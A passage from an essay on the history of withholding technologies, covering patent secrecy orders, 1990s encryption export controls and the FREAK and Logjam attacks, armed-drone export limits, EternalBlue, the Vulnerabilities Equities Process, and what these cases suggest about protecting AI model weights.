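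Much of the harm was temporary. The gap in citations came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and Du Pont's catalogues showed no difference by 1949. Gross describes this as a missing generation of inventions rather than a permanent loss of ideas. The effect on companies lasted longer, and applicants were still avoiding the affected fields in the late 1950s. Gross could not establish the effect on American invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

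### Encryption as a munition

Two wartime patent applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. The government also tried to restrain newer work in the field. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the NSA imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by a University of Wisconsin professor. An NSA employee warned an engineering institute that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could break export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk anyway.

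Export law became the main tool. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the same report, explains that officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and monitor what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to read foreign messages. We should therefore judge the controls by whose use of strong encryption they delayed and by how long.

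Companies could export mass-market software more easily if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. Many foreign buyers wanted keys longer than 56 bits.

Buyers could get encryption products from countries other than the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 such products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones. Some sellers suggested in their advertising that American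 products meant red tape and weak encryption.

The German company Brokat benefited from the American export controls by offering banks stronger encryption than the export versions of American browsers provided. Within about four years, it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue. The controls cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption.

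Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar write in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) that the 1999 count showed the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. A count can't show this, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. Demand was also growing with the internet. Part of the increase in the count came from better searching, as when Hoffman and colleagues discovered five products from one Mexican company. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for some of the Hoffman group's work.

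A product can also be on sale without many people using it. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets. The NSA had an interest in the controls, but the finding is plausible. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, and outside the United States that was often the weak version. The controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users. They did much less to stop banks, governments and careful criminals, who could buy foreign products, and intelligence agencies most wanted to read the messages of the governments and criminals.

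The government relaxed its export limits on 56-bit encryption in 1998, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most users after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that industry regarded the new rules, issued in January 2000, as a victory.

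### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

Web servers had to support the weak ciphers to connect to export versions of browsers, and many still supported them after the law had ended and nobody needed them. In 2015, researchers demonstrated two ways to exploit this.

In the first, called FREAK, an attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example on a public Wi-Fi network. The browser requests normal encryption, but the attacker changes the request to the export version. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which the browser accepts because of a bug. The attacker can break a key of that length and then read or alter the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted were at risk on 3 March. The share soon fell to 6.5% as operators removed the old ciphers. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, pointed out that government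 sites were vulnerable too, including the NSA's.

The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it needed no browser bug. It affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains, according to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. Of these sites, 92% used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of calculations for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The US export rules of the 1990s had limited these keys to a size that only the NSA was supposed to be able to break, but by 2015 a university team could do it. The researchers demonstrated the attacks themselves and did not report any criminal use.

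The 2015 version of *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* attributes decades of software vulnerability to the extra complexity of supporting two grades of encryption. The original argument was about foreign sales and lost intelligence. It did not cover this harm, which fell on later internet users everywhere, including the Americans whom the controls were supposed to protect.

### An export order for an AI model

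The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, Lawfare, 2026).

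As with encryption, a rule aimed at foreigners reduced what Americans could use. But Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, so it could restore access within weeks and left no weakened copies behind in other people's software.

### Armed drones and Chinese sales

The United States also limited exports of armed drones, partly under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement. Its members accept a strong presumption against exporting missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The rule covered the Reaper, the main American armed drone. The US government sold Reapers to a few close allies and turned down several other partners.

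China was not a member. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that 11 of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019 bought them from China. Figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported in early 2023, show that over about a decade China had delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries, while the United States had delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

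Critics of American limits on drone exports argue that the policy gave the market to China. Jordan, their best example, bought Chinese drones after Washington turned it down. Turkey, which also failed to get armed American drones, developed its own and became a major exporter. Both refusals shifted supply to sellers that placed fewer conditions on use.

The numbers alone don't show that restraint caused most of the Chinese sales. Chinese drones cost far less than Reapers, so some buyers would have chosen them anyway. Washington would also have refused some of China's customers, such as Myanmar, under almost any policy. Horowitz and colleagues found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones after 2011, which they attribute to China's entry into the market. This finding is consistent with China serving new customers or taking customers from the United States.

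A change in American policy provides a partial test of whether US export restraint was the main reason for Chinese drone sales. In July 2020 the United States decided to judge exports of drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour case by case, which made Reapers easier to export. If restraint had been the main reason, many buyers should have returned to American suppliers. China and Turkey continued to find customers, but by then they had established products, trained crews and repair contracts, so relaxing the policy might not have reversed the loss of buyers even if the policy had caused it.

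Buyers who turned to other suppliers did not always get an equally good weapon. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, and American officials reported that year that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones was fully fit for missions. R in the displacement calculation could be above one because the Chinese sales had fewer conditions, or below one because the drones flew less.

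Refusing exports did not remove the risk of capture. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 while the United States was operating it. To avoid that risk, the United States would have had to refrain from deploying the drone as well as from exporting it.

### EternalBlue

A software flaw is useful to a spy agency only while the software's maker doesn't know about it. The NSA found one in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network, and wrote a program, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit it. The program let an attacker take control of another computer without its user clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and that it produced exceptional intelligence.

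After the NSA learned that EternalBlue had been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

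WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, close to the nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues allow for a patch to reach all users. If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable. The attacks could still have done harm, because some hospitals ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, so it could reach patched computers.

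The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to obtain the NSA's tools. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group had used versions of related NSA tools by March 2016, about a year before the leak. It thought the group might have copied them from an attack the group had observed. An exploit is like Window in that anyone who sees it in use can learn how it works.

### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

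The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. The process predates the EternalBlue leak, but the White House published the current charter only in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security as well as the NSA and the CIA. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. It reviews each retained flaw every year, but some flaws are exempt, such as those covered by agreements with the companies that sold them.

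The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, whether a patch is possible and whether users would install it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and the effect on relations with companies and allies. Under its charter, the board also considers how likely adversaries are to discover the flaw or acquire knowledge of it, which covers both rediscovery and theft. The charter doesn't assign weights to these considerations.

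The trade-off can be written simply. Let v be the value of using a flaw for another year, and L the harm if a hostile party gets it. If ρ is the yearly chance that such a party finds it independently and σ the yearly chance that someone steals it, keeping it is worthwhile only if

v > (ρ + σ)L

Estimates of rediscovery differ widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits in 2017 and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile of flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public bug reports the same year and estimated 15% to 20%. At a constant yearly rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% on the first estimate and 56% to 67% on the second. Not every finder is hostile, so under each study's assumptions these figures are upper limits for ρ.

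The chance of theft is harder to estimate than the chance of rediscovery, and a theft can do more damage. Rediscovery usually exposes one flaw, but a thief can take the whole collection, as the Shadow Brokers did. A board that considers flaws one at a time may therefore underestimate the risk of the stockpile. If a theft led to $10 billion in harm, the amount NotPetya caused, a 1% yearly chance of theft would mean an expected loss of $100 million a year.

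The NSA would bear little of that loss. Commerce and Treasury sit on the board, so companies and hospitals have someone to speak for them, which British bomber crews lacked for much of the debate over Window. In contrast, the export order against Anthropic's models had no interagency review, and a Commerce Department official told Congress that it needed none, according to S&P Global (2026).

Both estimates of rediscovery also predate AI models that are good at finding flaws, such as Claude Mythos Preview. If AI raises ρ, an agency has less time to use a flaw before others find it and more reason to report it.

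### Why failures are easier to see

EternalBlue, an NSA exploit, became famous because it leaked. The public would not know about another exploit that the agency had kept secret for fifteen years. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how many flaws made up the other 9% or what happened to them.

Known cases can make withholding look less successful than it is if failures become public more often than successes. Suppose a government withholds 100 technologies and succeeds with 80. If the public learns about 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes, it hears of 18 failures and 8 successes. Withholding then appears to fail 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

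Arguments against AI export controls often start from such cases. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* draws its lesson from satellites and encryption, where foreign manufacturers advertised that their products were free of American export rules. Both cases are relevant to AI chips, but two cases chosen because controls failed can't show how often controls work.

Gross's patent data largely avoid this problem. Because the government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders together, he could study inventions that stayed secret along with any that leaked, though about a quarter of the orders are missing from the records he found. Ablon and Bogart's data also include exploits that stayed secret. They estimated that a quarter of exploits remain undiscovered for more than nine and a half years, while another quarter last less than about a year and a half.

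AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people and states have held back from promising technologies more often than we tend to assume. Uncompleted projects leave fewer traces, so histories of technology overlook them. The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which people had strong incentives to pursue a technology but pursued it much less than they could have, or not at all. Its examples include geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

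These collections contain counterexamples to the claim that someone will always build whatever is profitable. But they have the opposite selection problem, because they come from a search for restraint. Most of their cases also differ from a withheld weapon or AI model. Cost, public opposition and regulation held back nuclear power, and almost nobody was trying to stop a rival from copying a reactor. A developer that has finished a model must protect it from theft for as long as it stays ahead, while a country that never builds a technology has nothing to protect. The cases are therefore better evidence about agreements to slow AI research than about keeping a finished model secret.

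### How AI differs

Some of the historical technologies were far harder to copy than others. The table compares what someone would need in order to use a stolen or captured example, and how fast copies could spread.

| Technology | What a new user needs | How fast copies can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze | Factories that can make very tough miniature radio tubes | Months or years |
| Armed drone | Aircraft factories, data links and trained crews | Years |
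| Strong encryption | A published cipher and a competent programmer | As fast as people can download software |
| EternalBlue | A computer and some technical skill | Within hours of publication |
| Leading AI model | The weights, and enough chips to run them | Hours for the file, longer for the chips |

A stolen AI model is closest to EternalBlue in how fast it can spread, since both are files. But EternalBlue can run on a laptop, while the largest models need dozens of specialized chips, which limits who can use the weights at first. A government with its own data centres would face little delay, and others could rent computing power or wait for someone to make a smaller version.

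Independent development of AI is also unusually fast. The best open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. By comparison, patent secrecy lasted up to five years for some inventions, and the American lead in armed drones lasted about a decade. Delaying a rival by two years would have been a modest success with drones, but would span several generations of AI models. An AI developer would need to make good use of a much shorter delay, for example by helping defenders patch their software.

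Stolen model weights are also harder to counter than a leaked exploit. Microsoft's patch made EternalBlue useless against any computer that had it installed, even though the exploit remained online. No patch can make stolen weights stop working. Defenders can fix the flaws that the model finds, but whoever has the weights can keep using them to look for more.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can, however, let people use it without giving them a copy. Britain could not drop Window over Hamburg without letting the Germans collect the strips, and an American software company could not easily take back a browser it had sold abroad. An AI company that relies on hosting to control its model loses that control if somebody steals the weights, so it has a strong reason to spend more on protecting them.
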